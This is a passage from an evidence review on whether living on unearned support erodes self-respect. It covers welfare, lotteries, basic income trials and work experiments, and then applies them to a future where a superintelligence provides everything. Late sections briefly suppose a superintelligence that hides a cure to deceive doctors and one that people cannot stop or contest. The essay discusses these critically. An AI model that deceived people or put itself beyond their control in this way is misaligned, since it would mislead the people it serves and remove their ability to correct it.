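Experiments with food avoid this difficulty. In the early 1970s, Engberg and colleagues found that pigeons that had received free food were slower to start pecking a key paired with food, and suggested that they had learned to be lazy. Schwartz, Reisberg and Vollmeck found that free food had little effect on how quickly pigeons learned to peck. They attributed later differences in pecking to interfering habits the birds had acquired. For example, a pigeon that has learned to wait by the feeder may be too far from the key to peck it, even if it isn't lazy.

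Animals will work for food even when they could have the same food for free, which researchers call contrafreeloading. In 1963 Jensen trained 200 rats to press a lever for food and then gave them a full dish as well. About 44 percent still got more than half their food by pressing the lever. *Free food or earned food?* (Inglis, Forkmann and Lazarus, 1997) reports that many species prefer to work for food unless they are quite hungry. It suggests that animals learn how good a food source is by working for it, which is useful if the free food later runs out. *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food* (Neuringer, 1969) argues that producing food can itself be rewarding.

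The preference is far from universal. In *The preference of rats for free or response-produced food* (1973), Hothersall, Huey and Thatcher found that most of their rats preferred free food. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021) report that domestic cats do too. Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024) had 38 pet dogs eat ten meals, with half of each meal on a tray and half hidden in a fabric mat. The dogs were willing to search the mat while food was still on the tray, but they did not prefer the mat.

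Rothkoff and colleagues say that contrafreeloading depends partly on how hard the work is and whether the animal has done it before. They also cite three studies in which people preferred to work for a reward. Providing things for free therefore need not end all effort, especially if the work is easy or interesting. But a person who grows tomatoes for pleasure might still give up a dull warehouse job. Experiments on rats also can't show whether either choice would affect her self-respect.

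### The argument about welfare dependency

The American writer Charles Murray made the best-known case against welfare in *Losing Ground* (1984). He imagined a young unmarried couple, Harold and Phyllis, who are expecting a baby. In 1960, Harold's best choice is to take a badly paid job and marry Phyllis. By 1970, benefits are more generous and the rules have changed, so the couple do better in the short run if they stay unmarried, live together and rely on Phyllis's benefits. Harold is no lazier than before and is responding sensibly to the new rules, but he gains no work experience and may stay poor for longer.

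Murray also argued that when reformers stopped distinguishing between deserving and undeserving poor people, they took away the status that people on low wages had earned by supporting themselves. A cleaner who was proud of never claiming benefits might start to feel foolish. This harm would fall on people who do not receive support, so a study of recipients would miss it.

David Ellwood and Lawrence Summers replied in 1986 that the timing did not fit Murray's explanation of changes in family life. After the early 1970s, the real value of the main cash benefit for families fell and the share of children whose families received it hardly changed, yet the share of children living with single mothers kept rising. This weakens Murray's explanation, but it does not show that benefits have no effect on work.

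Both sides could cite research on how long claims last. In 1983 Mary Jo Bane and David Ellwood reported that most people who went on welfare left within two years, but a minority stayed for many years and accounted for most of the spending. Suppose each year eight people start claims that last one year, and two start claims that last ten. Four in five claims are short. But once the scheme has run for ten years, it always has eight short-term claimants and 20 long-term ones, so a visitor to the benefit office would mostly meet long-term claimants.

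Bane and Ellwood found in *Slipping into and out of Poverty* that most people who are poor at any one time are in the middle of a long spell of poverty. Some people also leave welfare and come back, so Gottschalk argues in *Has 'Welfare Dependency' Increased?* for measuring the time people spend off welfare as well as on it.

Long claims do not prove that welfare makes people passive. Suppose there are 100 claimants, half with a 50 percent chance of leaving each year and half with a 10 percent chance. In the first year, 30 percent of them leave. In the second, about 24 percent of those who remain leave, and in the third about 19 percent. The rate falls because the people most likely to leave go first, even though no one's own chance of leaving has changed. *Duration of Public Assistance Receipt* tried to adjust for such differences and still found that people became less likely to leave for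 good the longer they received benefits. Such adjustments rest on assumptions about unmeasured differences. Even if those assumptions are right, people may become less likely to leave because employers avoid applicants who have been out of work for years.

In *A Genealogy of "Dependency"* (1994), the philosopher Nancy Fraser and the historian Linda Gordon questioned the word "dependency" by tracing how its meaning changed. In preindustrial England, they argue, depending on someone meant being subordinate to them. This was normal for most people, including wage workers, and implied no personal failing. As industry grew, male workers came to regard wages as a form of independence, and people came to associate dependency with paupers, slaves, colonized people and housewives. By the late twentieth century, Americans often treated it as a character defect and associated it with single mothers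 on welfare, especially Black mothers.

This history suggests that depending on others is not shameful in itself, and that people judge some kinds of dependence much more harshly than others. An office worker may lose her home within months if her employer fires her, but few people call her dependent. But the history of a word cannot show whether benefits reduce effort, so Murray could accept all of it and still be right about Harold.

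### Incentive traps

An incentive trap and a psychological trap can look the same from outside. In an incentive trap, people gain little or nothing from earning more because they lose benefits or pay more tax. In a psychological trap, they would gain from acting but no longer try, perhaps because they expect to fail.

Suppose a mother receives $800 a month and could work 80 hours a month at $12 an hour. Travel and childcare would cost her $150. The table shows what happens if the government takes back 80 cents or 40 cents of her benefit for each dollar she earns.

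| | Loses 80 cents per dollar | Loses 40 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $960 | $960 |
| Remaining benefit | $32 | $416 |
| Travel and childcare | −$150 | −$150 |
| Total | $842 | $1,226 |
| Gain from working | $42 | $426 |
| Gain per hour | $0.53 | $5.33 |

Under the stricter rule, she would work for about 53 cents an hour. If she turns the job down, it may simply be because she worked out how little she would gain. If the government changes the rule and she takes the job, the problem was the incentive, and a course to build her confidence would have wasted her time. If she still turns it down, she may have lost confidence, or she may have a child who is often ill.

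*Food aid and dependency syndrome in Ethiopia* distinguishes the worry that people will lose the motivation to work after receiving food from the worry that they will deliberately work less to qualify for it. Changing the eligibility rules could solve the second problem but not the first.

### What happened to people who received support

*Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2017) analysed seven randomized trials of government cash programs in Honduras, Indonesia, Mexico, Morocco, Nicaragua and the Philippines. It found no systematic evidence that the payments discouraged work.

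The payments covered only part of what a family needed, though, and most recipients were too poor to stop working. The trials therefore count against the idea that any regular help makes people idle, but they do not show what would happen if people could live well without working (the next section covers trials of basic income). They are also weak evidence about self-respect, since someone can feel better or worse about herself while working the same hours.

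Support might affect the next generation more than the recipients. President George Bush said in 1992 that welfare was "never supposed to be passed from generation to generation like a legacy" (quoted in Microeconomic Insights). Children of claimants do claim more often, but that may be because they also inherit poverty or poor health. *Family Welfare Cultures* (Dahl, Kostøl and Mogstad, 2013) studied disability benefits in Norway to separate these explanations. Rejected applicants there can appeal to a randomly assigned judge. Some judges are more lenient than others, so some parents received the benefit only because they got a lenient judge.

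When a parent received the benefit, an adult child's chance of later receiving it rose by 12 percentage points. Close neighbours' claims had little effect. Dahl and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the children had changed their minds about whether it was worth applying, or about the stigma of claiming.

This is strong evidence that claiming can spread within families, but not that the children lost initiative. Applying takes effort, and the children still had to satisfy officials or a judge that they qualified. Some may have been ill already and learned from a parent that an application could succeed. The study did not measure self-respect, and if the children became less ashamed of claiming, they could have claimed more and also respected themselves more. The result applies only to borderline cases, because parents who were clearly disabled would have received the benefit without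 an appeal.

Evidence on emergency relief is less rigorous. ENN's *Dependency and Humanitarian Relief* summarizes a 2005 review by Paul Harvey and Jeremy Lind, who found little evidence that relief undermines initiative. They also found that people relied on relief less than agencies assumed, partly because deliveries were too unreliable to depend on. The review is therefore weak evidence about how people would respond to relief they could count on.

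Harvey and Lind argue that people in acute danger should be able to depend on aid, and that agencies sometimes use fears of dependency to justify cutting it. They treat the shame of relying on outsiders separately from loss of initiative. A refugee may work whenever he can and still be ashamed that he needs food parcels. Cutting his rations to encourage him to work may therefore leave him hungrier without reducing his shame.

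Humanitarian Practice Network's *In praise of dependency* adds an idea from the psychologist George Kelly, that everyone meets their needs by depending on many people and things. On this view, a refugee is vulnerable partly because he has only one source of food. A second source, such as a plot of land or permission to work, would make him less vulnerable without taking away the first.

### Telling passivity from lack of opportunity

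An evaluator who finds recipients doing little should first check what they could have done. The signs below follow from the evidence above, though nobody seems to have tested them as a set.

| What to check | Suggests lack of opportunity | Suggests passivity |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs or tasks within reach | Few exist, or people apply and are turned down | Suitable ones exist, but people do not try for them |
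| Gain from working | Effort rises when people can keep more of their pay | Effort stays low even when the gain is large |
| Rest of life | People are busy with children, repairs or friends | People have also stopped doing things they used to enjoy |
| Expectations | People's doubts match what happened to others like them | People expect to fail even at things they recently did well |
| After an easy success | Little changes, because the obstacle remains | People attempt more |

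None of these signs is enough by itself to show that support has made someone passive. Depression, pain and exhaustion can look like passivity, and they need treatment rather than incentives. People may also have good reasons to wait for help. The nursing-home residents, for example, got company when they let carers dress them. Some people may prefer a quiet life, which need not trouble them if it meets their own standards.

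A trial can separate some of these explanations. Suppose a town has 200 long-term claimants and offers a randomly chosen half of them a job near home, with childcare and a real gain in income. If 60 of those 100 take the job, while only 10 of the other 100 find work, then about half of the claimants were willing to work but lacked a suitable job. The 40 who refused may not be passive, so the town should ask them why they refused. If some expect to fail, it should let them try work they have done before for a few days, with no loss of benefit if they leave.

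## Testing what happens when people receive income without need or work

Researchers who study claimants struggle to separate the effects of support from those of poverty, illness and other people's contempt. People who win a lottery or inherit a fortune also live partly on money they did not earn, but they did not have to be in need or convince an official that they were. If unearned income damages self-respect by itself, it should damage theirs too.

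### Lottery winners

The psychologist Philip Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 people who had won at least $50,000 in the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas. They also included 29 people paralysed in accidents. According to *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), the winners were no happier than their neighbours and took less pleasure in ordinary events.

The study had only 22 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Brickman et al. (1978)* records that 48 percent of the winners did not respond, and those winners may have felt differently from the ones who did.

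*A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, from the Swedish Institute for Social Research, describes a much larger study by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini. In 2016 they surveyed 3,334 people who had played one of two Swedish lotteries five to 22 years earlier. Just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor (about $230,000 in 2011), and the rest had won less or nothing. Chance decides which players win, so large differences between winners and other players probably result from the money.

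| What people rated | Effect of a large prize |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | Higher, even more than ten years later |
| Satisfaction with their own finances | Much higher |
| Satisfaction with health, friends and family | No clear effect |
| Happiness | Slightly higher, but this could be due to chance |
| Mental health | No clear effect |

Lindqvist suggests that people judge their happiness by how they feel at the moment, and their satisfaction by what they think they can demand of life. Even the effect on satisfaction was small. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from the Swedish data of 0.034 standard deviations per $100,000, or about 0.08 for a $230,000 prize.

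The mental health result is the most relevant to self-respect because the questions covered feeling important and being able to solve everyday problems. Winners' answers to one of these questions could have worsened without lowering the overall score, but nothing in the score suggests that unearned money made them feel useless.

However, few of these prizes would support someone for life. Many winners of large prizes cut their working hours, and most still had much of the money ten years later. The study is therefore better evidence about people who have savings and a job than about people who live entirely on what others provide.

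### Heirs and self-made millionaires

Heirs can be better provided for than most lottery winners, and some never need to work. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie thought a large inheritance "generally deadens the talents and energies" of the child who receives it. Economists have found that people who inherit a lot work less, but that does not show they think less of themselves.

Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, analysed two surveys of about 2,000 millionaires each, in 17 countries. The millionaires named the main sources of their wealth. The researchers counted inheritance and marriage as unearned, and sources such as savings, bonuses and business profits as earned. The table compares people at the two extremes, after adjusting for differences such as age, country and total wealth.

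| Survey | All main sources earned | All main sources unearned |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life (1 to 7) | 5.88 | 5.66 |
| Happiness (1 to 10) | 7.89 | 7.66 |

People who had earned their money were a little happier in both surveys, but the others were not miserable. The pattern between the extremes was irregular. In the first survey, the most satisfied group was 13 people who had earned only a third of their sources of wealth.

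Selection could explain the small gap. The first survey excluded anyone worth less than $1.5 million, and the second anyone worth less than $1 million, so both missed people who built businesses and lost them, as well as heirs who lost their fortunes. The self-made millionaires in the surveys had all succeeded at something difficult, while the heirs only had to keep some of what they were given. The self-made millionaires' higher ratings may therefore come from success rather than from having earned their living. Cheerful people may also be better at making money.

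Rich people do not all stop working once they can afford to. *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires*, by Smeets, Whillans and colleagues, found that wealthy Dutch people spent as much time working as the general population, but spent more of their leisure on active pursuits such as exercise and volunteering and less on passive ones such as television. The wealthy group was not limited to heirs, so some may have become rich because they liked working.

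### Basic income trials

A basic income is a regular payment that people receive whether or not they work. It is closer than a lottery prize to what a superintelligence would provide, because people can count on it every month.

In the German trial that Bohmann and colleagues report, 107 people received €1,200 a month, tax-free, from 2021 to 2024, on the sole condition that they answer surveys. The researchers compared them with 1,580 people who did not receive the money. All the participants were aged 21 to 40, lived alone when they joined and had below-average incomes. More than two million people had volunteered, and recipients were chosen at random from groups of similar participants. A charity funded by donations paid for the trial income, so recipients did not have to prove to an office that they deserved help.

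Recipients reported better mental health and more control over their lives, each by about 0.3 standard deviations. An update in March 2026 added results from 18 months after the last payment. The table shows the differences between recipients and the comparison group in standard deviations.

| Outcome | While payments lasted | 18 months after they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health and wellbeing combined | 0.38 | 0.36 |
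| Finding life meaningful | 0.25 | About 0.3 |
| Satisfaction with income | 0.55 | 0.13 (could be chance) |
| Satisfaction with work | 0.14 (could be chance) | 0.22 |

The measure in the second row comes closest to Rawls's idea that self-respect includes believing one's plan of life is worth carrying out. The money did not make recipients' lives feel empty, which critics of basic income might have feared. But about half of the difference between the groups arose because the comparison group came to find life less meaningful. Some of them may have been disappointed at missing out, although Bohmann and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the results.

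The lasting benefits may come from what people did with the money. Recipients saved more than a third of it and gave 7 to 8 percent to friends, relatives and charities. They also spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. When the payments stopped, they still had their savings and perhaps their new habits.

Another trial, run by the American organization OpenResearch, paid people $1,000 a month for three years. According to Bohmann and colleagues, its results rule out an improvement in mental health of more than about 0.03 standard deviations. They suggest that the American payment had less effect because recipients shared it with their households, which had three members on average. The American recipients were also poorer, and many were single mothers. They may have had to spend the money on needs that German health insurance and benefits already cover. The trials differed in so many ways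 that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

The effects on work differed too. The American recipients became less likely to work or look for work. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) reports that the German payments had essentially no effect on whether people had a job, though recipients shifted slightly towards part-time work.

The German trial is therefore good evidence that people can receive a generous income and feel more in control of their lives. It is weak evidence about life without work, because 94 percent of recipients had paid work when it began. They also knew the payments would end after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep their jobs.

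### What unemployed people lost in Marienthal

The best-known study of people without work was done in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large factory closed during the Great Depression. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published it in 1933. Their team collected material over six months, including 62 life histories, time sheets from 80 people and records on 478 families, according to the history website Migrant Knowledge (2020).

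The villagers had more free time than ever but did less with it. According to the opening remarks of the English edition, *Marienthal* (2017), long unemployment made people apathetic, and they stopped using even the few opportunities they had left. One woman said she longed to return to the factory and added, "It's not only for the money".

Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with other people, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. A basic income provides none of them directly.

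But the villagers had also become poor, and hunger or worry could have made them apathetic. The whole village lost its work at once, so they could not easily turn to employed neighbours for help. Clavey (2019) writes that the researchers took part in Austrian Marxist debates about the future of the working class, which may have influenced what they looked for.

Ninety years later, the municipality that includes Marienthal guaranteed a job to everyone who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025) randomly divided the first 62 participants into two groups, and one group started work four months after the other. Everyone who was offered a job took it. Those who had started work reported more structured days, more social contact, a stronger sense of shared purpose and more recognition than those still waiting.

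The final version of *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026) estimates that participants' incomes rose by €102, which is probably too little to explain all these benefits. But nobody received the same amount without a job, so the program could not fully separate the value of work from the value of money.

### Paid work or the same money in a refugee camp

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) compared being paid to work with receiving money without a job among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who cannot legally take ordinary jobs there. For eight weeks, one group received about 450 taka ($5.30) a week for a job, and another received 450 taka just for answering a short weekly survey. A third group answered the same survey for 50 taka.

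The workers walked around their part of the camp four times a day and marked on picture sheets what 15 neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. Hussam and colleagues told the workers that aid organizations needed the information to plan services.

On an index of wellbeing that covered depression, stress, self-worth and similar measures, the workers scored 0.21 points higher than the group that received 50 taka. Those who received the larger payment without the job scored only 0.06 points higher, which could be due to chance. After the eight weeks, about 70 percent of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. Most of these still chose to work when offered 200 taka to answer a survey instead.

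Hussam and colleagues then examined why the work had been valuable. To measure self-worth, they asked people to give a 10 to the person who brought the most value to their family, then rate themselves on the same scale. They asked a similar question about the community.

| Possible benefit of the job | What Hussam and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Usefulness to the family | Workers ranked themselves 0.17 standard deviations higher than people who received the same money without work |
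| Status in the community | Workers ranked themselves slightly higher, but little of this remained after adjusting for their rank in the family |
| Company | Workers had about half a conversation more a day, which could be due to chance, and it came on their days off |
| Structure | Workers with a calendar of their working days did no better than those who learned their schedule week by week |
| Relief from boredom | People who had been idle for longer each day did not benefit more |

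These results favour usefulness but don't settle the question. Only the calendar was assigned at random, and workers without one still had a schedule. The job may also have given people status that the question about the community did not measure. Being called an employee was not enough by itself, because workers' wellbeing was lower the longer it had been since they last worked.

Men and women seem to have reacted differently to money without work. Women ranked themselves higher in their families whether they got the job or only the money. Men ranked themselves higher if they got the job, but lower if they got only the money. The men's families received the same amount in both cases, so earning it seems to have mattered to the men. Many of them probably believed that a man should provide for his family, and a payment for a five-minute survey did not let them meet that standard.

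Hussam and colleagues created the job for the experiment, so work can do people good even when it does not come from the ordinary labour market. But the workers had heard that the job served a purpose. If they had learned that nobody would use their sheets, it might have become another way to pass the time. The trial was also short, and its participants had lost their homes and had very little to do, so a part-time job may have meant more to them than it would to someone with a comfortable income and many hobbies.

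### Retirement

Self-respect cannot always require a job, since many people live well after they retire. In the second survey of millionaires, retired people were somewhat happier than the others, even after Donnelly and colleagues adjusted for age and wealth. In the first survey, the difference in life satisfaction was small enough to be due to chance. But rich retirees are not typical, and people who expect to enjoy retirement may retire sooner.

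Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found in German survey data that unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they had no job before or after. The researchers explain this by a change in what society expects of them. Retired people are no longer expected to work, so they no longer fall short by not having a job, even if they spend their days as they did before. Some of the improvement could also come from no longer having to apply for jobs or deal with the employment office.

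Retirement therefore suggests that the reason for not working can matter more than the lack of work. Most pensioners can also tell themselves that they paid for their pensions, and they have had decades to make friends and prove what they can do. Someone who has never had a job may find it harder to live without one.

### Living among people who must work

Lottery winners, heirs and pensioners live among people who still have to work, so their experience could be better or worse than that of people in a society where nobody has to. A winner can enjoy being richer than she was and, unless everyone wins the same prize, richer than her neighbours. She can also give money to a brother who is behind with his rent, as some of the German recipients may have done, but he would not need it if he had won too. If she misses being useful, she can train as a nurse, because hospitals still need nurses.

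On the other hand, an heir who has never worked may feel ashamed because everyone he knows earns a living. He might feel no shame if nobody worked, just as a pensioner feels none among other pensioners. The studies of winners and heirs cannot show which of these effects would be stronger, because none covered a place where everyone was provided for and nobody's work was needed.

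## Applying the evidence to a superintelligence that provides everything

Suppose a superintelligence grows the food, builds the houses, treats the sick and runs the power stations for everyone on Earth. It does nearly every task better than the best person, and it needs nothing from people. Assume too that it means well and its supply is reliable. A lottery winner today can still train as a nurse and be needed, but hospitals in this world don't need human nurses.

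In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) calls this condition "post-instrumentality", because people's efforts no longer serve any practical purpose. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom distinguishes "shallow redundancy", the loss of paid work, from "deep redundancy", in which even self-improvement becomes pointless. For example, nanobots could exercise people's bodies while they slept, and brain editing could give them skills without study. The evidence in earlier sections is mostly about shallow redundancy, since nobody has studied people who can gain skills without effort.

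### Setting the conditions one at a time

Everyone would receive this support, so receiving it would reveal nothing about anyone. Americans expected less stigma from Social Security than from means-tested programs, and people in New York State hid food benefits less where more of their neighbours received them. Both results suggest that people would feel less shame about support that everyone receives.

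Receiving support from a machine should also reduce the fear of judgment, as it did when people imagined collecting an embarrassing medicine from a robot. Other people could still judge, but for a different reason. Some observers see employees who use AI as lazy partly because others manage without it. If everyone depended on the machine, people might instead look down on neighbours who waste their days.

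The effect of similarity is less clear. In the 1974 experiment, aid from a dissimilar person raised self-esteem, and a superintelligence would be very unlike the people it helped. But workers found help from ChatGPT more threatening than help from a colleague, and unrequested AI help lowered people's confidence, particularly when the AI seemed very knowledgeable.

A superintelligence that provides everything would have more resources than any previous giver. In the token game, aid from a rich player lowered people's self-ratings, perhaps because that player sacrificed so little. Aid from a superintelligence with limitless resources might have the same effect, since it could not sacrifice anything, though people may feel less pitied if they doubt that it has opinions about them.

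The gap in status would probably be permanent. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, argues that people left with only a small share of the universe's matter could never grow into the equals of the strongest AIs. In Nadler's model, people calmly accept complete solutions to their problems when the gap in status seems both stable and deserved. People born into this world might accept them in that way. Others might think the gap is permanent but undeserved, and the model as described earlier does not cover that combination.

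Nobody could repay the superintelligence, and equity theory predicts that this would leave everyone feeling indebted for life. The model of Gao and colleagues predicts the opposite. If the superintelligence gives up nothing and expects nothing back, H and E are both zero in their equations, and the value of accepting help is

θP + (1 − θ)[φ × 0 − (1 − |φ|) × 0] = θP

The result is positive for anyone who wants the help at all, including guilt-prone people. Gao and colleagues fitted their model to students who believed that people were helping them, so applying it to a superintelligence is only a calculation. But the result agrees with the study in which employees felt less indebted after asking AI instead of colleagues.

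People could decide what to eat, where to live and when to get up more freely than any disabled person with a personal budget can today, but they might have no control over whether the supply continued. The revised theory of learned helplessness gives little reason to think that reliable plenty would make them passive, but they might cope badly if the supply failed.

If a superintelligence provided everything, effort would no longer change anyone's material situation, though it would still improve skills such as playing the piano. In the Rohingya trial, men who received money without work ranked themselves lower in their families, while women ranked themselves higher. The people most at risk of losing self-respect may therefore be those who believe they ought to provide for others.

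### Why there is no single prediction

These conditions affect different parts of self-respect. Suppose Ana has lived on disability benefit for 12 years and told nobody, while her neighbour Viktor is a surgeon whom patients travel a long way to see. Once the superintelligence takes over, Ana no longer has anything to hide, and officials stop questioning her. Viktor still has the same rights as everyone else, but he may doubt that anything he plans to do is worth the effort.

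If Ana's self-esteem rose by four points on Rosenberg's scale and Viktor's fell by four, their average would not change, and an evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that the superintelligence had no effect on self-esteem. One person could also have mixed results, as Viktor would if he became less afraid of needing care in old age but also less proud of himself.

Adding up the effects from earlier studies would not settle which change is larger, because the studies measured different things. The gap in stigma between Social Security and means-tested programs was larger, in standard deviations, than the gain in how useful refugees felt to their families when they worked for their money. But the stigma figure comes from Americans imagining a benefit, and the usefulness figure comes from refugees doing a job for eight weeks. The difference in size therefore does not show that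 shame matters more than usefulness.

### How far the evidence reaches

No study has covered a whole population that depended on one provider for life. Every recipient in the studies lived in a society where most people supported themselves. Nursing-home residents may depend on others until they die, but most lived as adults for decades before they needed care.

It is hard to predict results so far outside the range of the New York data. Suppose 20 percent of a recipient's neighbours receive SNAP now. If the share of recipients who fail to report it kept falling by 0.9 points for every 10-point rise in the share of neighbours receiving it, it would fall from 25 to about 18 percent by the time everyone received SNAP. But nobody could hide a benefit that everyone was known to receive, so the trend probably understates how much shame would fall.

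We don't even know whether the evidence overstates or understates how much people would miss being useful. They might stop missing useful work after a year, as many retired people seem to, or miss it more after 30 years. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites retirees as a good example of people whose identity no longer rests on paid work. However, most retirees can look back on a career and feel they have earned their rest.

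Attitudes toward dependence could also change. Fraser and Gordon's history suggests that people in preindustrial England thought it normal to depend on a superior, so a future society might come to think the same. That could spare people shame, but it could also teach them to accept a low position.

Present AI systems are a poor guide to how depending on a superintelligence would affect self-respect. Young adults surveyed for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) connected dependence on chatbots with losing their abilities, but employers and friends still value those abilities. Losing a skill may hurt these young adults more than it would hurt people whose skills nobody needs, or it may hurt them less because they can still decide to practise.

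### Whether a comfortable life would be enough

Bostrom is optimistic about shallow redundancy. He thinks people could live well without jobs if their culture taught them to enjoy things such as art, sport, nature and conversation.

Bostrom is also fairly optimistic about deep redundancy. According to Hammerton, Bostrom argues that life could contain enough pleasure and beauty to make up for some loss of meaning, and that an AI could design absorbing challenges for people, which he calls "artificial purpose". Bostrom also questions whether a meaningful life requires achievement. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, people must produce something of value for their lives to be meaningful, which redundant people could not do. Bostrom asks why being virtuous and loving what is good isn't enough.

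This answer fits appraisal self-respect well. A superintelligence could write a better apology than Viktor could, but it could not be sorry in his place. He could still judge himself by whether he is honest and keeps his promises. But Hammerton objects that Bostrom does not explain how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning, or systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals.

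*Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, arranges Bostrom's proposals by how strict people are about what counts as cheating. People who object only to artificial bliss could spend their time appreciating art. Those who want a chance of failure could climb Everest, since even now a helicopter ride to the top would not count as climbing it.

People who want to make a difference to someone else are harder to satisfy. In one proposal, person A promises to be sad unless person B climbs Everest, so B can save A from sadness by climbing it. *Book Review* calls such solutions a little gimmicky, and the refugee trial suggests one reason they might fail. Workers in the trial believed that aid organizations needed their information, but B would know that A had invented the need for B's benefit.

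*Book Review* also doubts that sport would stay interesting. If a computer could predict from genes and training exactly how much each person would lift next year, a contest would reveal little. The review prefers an idea Bostrom mentions only briefly, which is to have zones where the superintelligence does not help. A climber who fell into a crevasse there could die, so her skill would matter. But people would have to decide whether to rescue a dying climber who changes her mind, and the review suggests that such political questions could themselves give people a purpose.

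A superintelligence could also leave some problems for people to solve. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* mentions the danger of solving too many of the problems that give people meaningful challenges. But if the superintelligence had already found a cure for a disease and hid it so that doctors could enjoy looking for it, it would be deceiving them as the baker's brother deceived her, and patients would go without the cure in the meantime.

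### Whether people would still need one another

In *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that even if AI works as intended, superintelligent tools will serve people's interests "too well" and so erode their dependence on one another. He calls this speculative. Tran (2025) heard Williams give a similar warning at a panel and objects, in *A pragmatic opinion on “The impact of AI on society”*, that he offered no empirical evidence.

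People now look up directions and restaurants instead of asking someone. In *Let Me Google that For You*, Littlejohn wonders whether people already feel they are no longer needed, and whether this explains some of the rise in anxiety and depression over the past 15 years. This is a conjecture, and many other things changed in those years.

The closest evidence is mixed. Office workers who imagined using AI said they would be slightly less likely to ask a colleague for help. But Germans who received a basic income spent more time with friends, so people who need less from others do not necessarily withdraw from them.

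Spending time together may not replace being needed, though. In the refugee camp, the job seemed to help people more by making them feel useful to their families than by giving them company. A grandfather whose grandchildren visit because they love him may still wish they would ask him how to sharpen a saw. Williams's prediction depends largely on whether being wanted can make up for not being needed, which no study has tested.

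### Whether depending on goodwill is degrading

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that life under a superintelligence would be a kind of slavery even if it treated everyone well. He relies on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, in which someone dominates you to the extent that they can arbitrarily interfere in some of your choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces them to consider your interests as you see them. They dominate you even if they never use this power, just as a dog that is allowed to roam the house is still a pet.

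Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, and that people are free only if they can effectively contest decisions. For that, they would need to be able to stop the AI, not just be consulted by it, and writers on superintelligence usually assume that it could defeat any attempt to stop it.

The designers of a superintelligence might try to make it incapable of wanting to harm anyone. Sparrow doubts that they could, and warns that making its motives permanent would be dangerous if it had misunderstood people's interests. He concludes that if research on AI might lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to pursue it.

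Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", a test of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. He thinks people would try to please a superintelligence and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about its reaction. Researchers could check these predictions, but the test relies on people usually judging their relationships accurately. The wife in 1900 may have looked her husband in the eye because it had never occurred to her to question his authority, so people's calm around a superintelligence would not prove Sparrow wrong.

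*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that a world run by a superintelligence could still leave people's decisions their own. People obey the laws of physics in every detail, yet physics does not coerce them. The comparison works only if the superintelligence is as predictable as physics, so that nobody has to flatter it.

Sparrow makes a strong case that people would lack freedom in Pettit's sense, but they would not necessarily lose self-respect. Many religious believers think they depend completely on a superior being whom they can never repay, and do not feel degraded by this dependence. They usually also believe that this being made them for a purpose, a claim a superintelligence could not honestly make. If nobody controlled the superintelligence, everyone would be equally subject to it, so people could still regard each other as equals. Whether that is enough for self-respect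 depends on whether self-respect requires equality only with other people or also with anyone who has power over you.

### Comparing two schemes

Suppose two countries have equally capable and friendly superintelligences. In the first, which uses a request scheme, people tell the system what they want. It assesses each request and delivers the finished result, and it steps in when it notices a problem. It decides where to build roads and what schools should teach.

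The second country uses a share scheme, in which everyone receives an equal share of what the system produces and can spend it without giving a reason. The system will do a task for someone or teach them to do it, whichever they ask for. People vote on common decisions after hearing the system's advice.

Under the request scheme, Ana can ask for a boat, and the system will build her an excellent one overnight if it agrees that she should have it. Under the share scheme, she can order the same boat or spend a year learning to build one herself, though hers would be worse.

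The table rates the evidence for each of the share scheme's choices. "Good" means randomized studies in more than one setting support the choice, "some" means one such study or several weaker ones do, and "weak" means the results conflict or are only indirect. The ratings apply to help from people, governments and today's machines, so all would be lower for a superintelligence.

| Feature | Request scheme | Share scheme | Evidence for the share scheme's choice |
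|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | The system assesses each request | Everyone, without applying | Good for reducing shame, indirect for self-respect |
| What people receive | Finished goods and services | A share to spend as they like | Weak, because reactions to cash and goods vary with the giver |
| Who starts | The system may step in unasked | The person asks | Good for help with tasks |
| Doing or teaching | The system finishes the task | The system teaches if asked | Some for keeping skills, weak for self-esteem |
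| Common decisions | The system makes them | People vote | Weak, because studies of control covered people's own care |
| Useful work | None | Any jobs that voters reserve for people | Some, mainly from one eight-week trial |
| Correcting mistakes | The system does it quietly | The system tells the person | Weak, because short experiments favour discreet help but honesty favours telling |

The share scheme is better supported overall, mostly because it should cause less shame. The evidence is weaker for the features that might make people's plans seem worthwhile. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* supports some of these features for other reasons. It argues for AI tools that people use over systems that decide for them, and for communities deciding together how much is enough.

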